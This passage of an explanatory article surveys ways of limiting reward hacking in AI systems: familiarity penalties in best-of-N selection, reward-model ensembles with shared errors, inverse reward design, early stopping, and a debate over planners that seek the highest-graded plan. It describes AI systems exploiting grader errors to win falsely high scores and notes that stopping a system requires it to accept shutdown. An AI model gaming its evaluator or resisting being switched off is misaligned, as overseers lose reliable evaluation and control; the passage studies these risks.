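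| Varied hard reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the damage from a large N in all three cases. On the harder problems, though, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked better than combining familiarity with the model's score, because the penalty can't correct a score that is mostly misleading.

Familiar answers aren't necessarily correct either. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, so the penalty's benefit may come partly from favoring the usual format. Making the small network better at prediction didn't help, because it then predicted unusual responses well too and couldn't distinguish them from familiar ones.

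### Using several scorers

Another way to detect uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. Suppose three models score one answer 7, 7 and 6, and another 10, 9 and 2. The second has the higher average, but a cautious developer could use each answer's lowest score and choose the first. This works only if at least one model gives a bad answer a low score, because an answer that all three overrate can still win.

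Averaging several scorers also helps less when they share errors. In the earlier example with 100 options, the highest-scoring option was worth 1.77 on average, while the best option was worth 2.51. Averaging five scorers with independent errors would raise the 1.77 to 2.29. If half of each scorer's error variance were common to all of them, five scorers would raise it only to 1.98, and no number of scorers could raise it above 2.05.

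Reward models can easily share errors, since developers often train them on the same comparisons or start from the same language model. The ring attack worked against Go programs with two kinds of neural network. When Liu and colleagues tried an ensemble of reward models on a language model, the true reward rose only slightly above the reference policy's. Neth adds that even a set of proxies can leave out something important if nobody can measure it.

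### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the designer's reward function as a clue to what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. The system then asks which true rewards would have led the designer to write that reward:

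P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward, design environment) × P(true reward)

In the best-known example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and writes a reward with dirt and grass in mind. The designer doesn't think of lava, so the reward includes no penalty for it. A robot that takes this reward literally will walk through lava if that is the shortest route.

Suppose the true value of crossing lava could be −10, 0 or +10, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. The designer would have written the same reward in all three cases, because the design environment contained no lava. The stated reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and each value still has a probability of one third.

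Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. If crossing saves 3 points of travel time, the average gain is 3, so a robot that maximises the average will cross. A robot that plans for the worst case, −7, will go round.

This caution would also make the robot avoid harmless new surfaces such as gravel. It also depends on the robot detecting that lava is different from anything in the design environment. If its sensors classify lava as dirt, the robot will apply the reward for dirt without caution.

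### Revising the objective or stopping

A designer could also change the proxy as conditions change. Neth discusses a proposal by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy always uses the two attributes where extra resources would raise true utility the most and the least. The system moves resources from the least valuable use to the most valuable one while keeping everything else fixed, and then the designer chooses the attributes again. Under their Compactness condition, this leads to the best possible state.

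But the designer has to know how much every attribute matters in every state, and someone who could measure all that would have little need for a proxy. Neth also points out that keeping an attribute fixed may be impossible if nobody can measure it.

Neth's less demanding alternative is to maximise the best available proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stop and look for a better one. This only requires knowing whether things are getting better or worse. The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues instead requires a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward.

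This strategy might never reach the best state, and the first step might make things worse. The direction of change can also be hard to judge. If a recommendation system makes people unhappy only after a year of use, its designers will notice the fall in true utility too late. A natural disaster might lower true utility while the system is doing good, or other improvements might hide the harm it does. Stopping an AI system also requires that it let people switch it off.

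### Should an AI look for the highest-rated plan at all?

Some AI safety researchers think it is a mistake to design an AI so that one part proposes plans, another part grades them, and the AI aims to find the plan with the highest grade. If people want diamonds, the grader might predict how many diamonds each plan will produce. The AI then aims for high predictions, so a plan that gets a falsely high prediction serves its aim as well as one that produces diamonds. For the design to work, the grader would need to have no exploitable errors on any plan the AI could think of. Adding more graders, or better ones, would still leave the AI aiming for high grades.

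One argument is based on a comparison between two children. The first cares about being judged hard-working by their mother and so has reason to deceive her, while the second cares about working hard and gains nothing from deceiving her. The second child still compares plans, but considers only a few and doesn't search for the one that would most impress their own judgement. If they noticed that a way of thinking tended to produce plans that fooled them, they would avoid it, because being fooled would lead to less work. On this view, an AI that cared about diamonds would likewise choose safer ways to search for plans.

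Other researchers reply that any capable planner has to evaluate plans somehow. People will still need a safe way to get the benefits of planning unless planning turns out to be unnecessary or everyone agrees not to build systems that search for highly rated plans. Considering fewer plans reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since the planner still chooses the one it rates highest. People consider few plans and mean well, yet they still fall for scams and cults. It's also unclear how to train an AI to care about diamonds instead of high ratings for its plans.

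If a more thorough search finds better plans, an AI that limits its search out of caution may lose to a less cautious competitor. Defenders of the cautious design answer that searching every plan wastes computation and turns up the plans the evaluator misjudges most, so a capable agent would have its own reasons to avoid doing so.

One suggested compromise is to choose plans at random, with higher-rated plans more likely. The usual formula makes each plan's probability proportional to e^(score/β), as a KL penalty does when all plans start out equally likely. Choosing at random helps when scores are close, but if one faulty plan scores far above the rest, the AI will still choose it almost every time.
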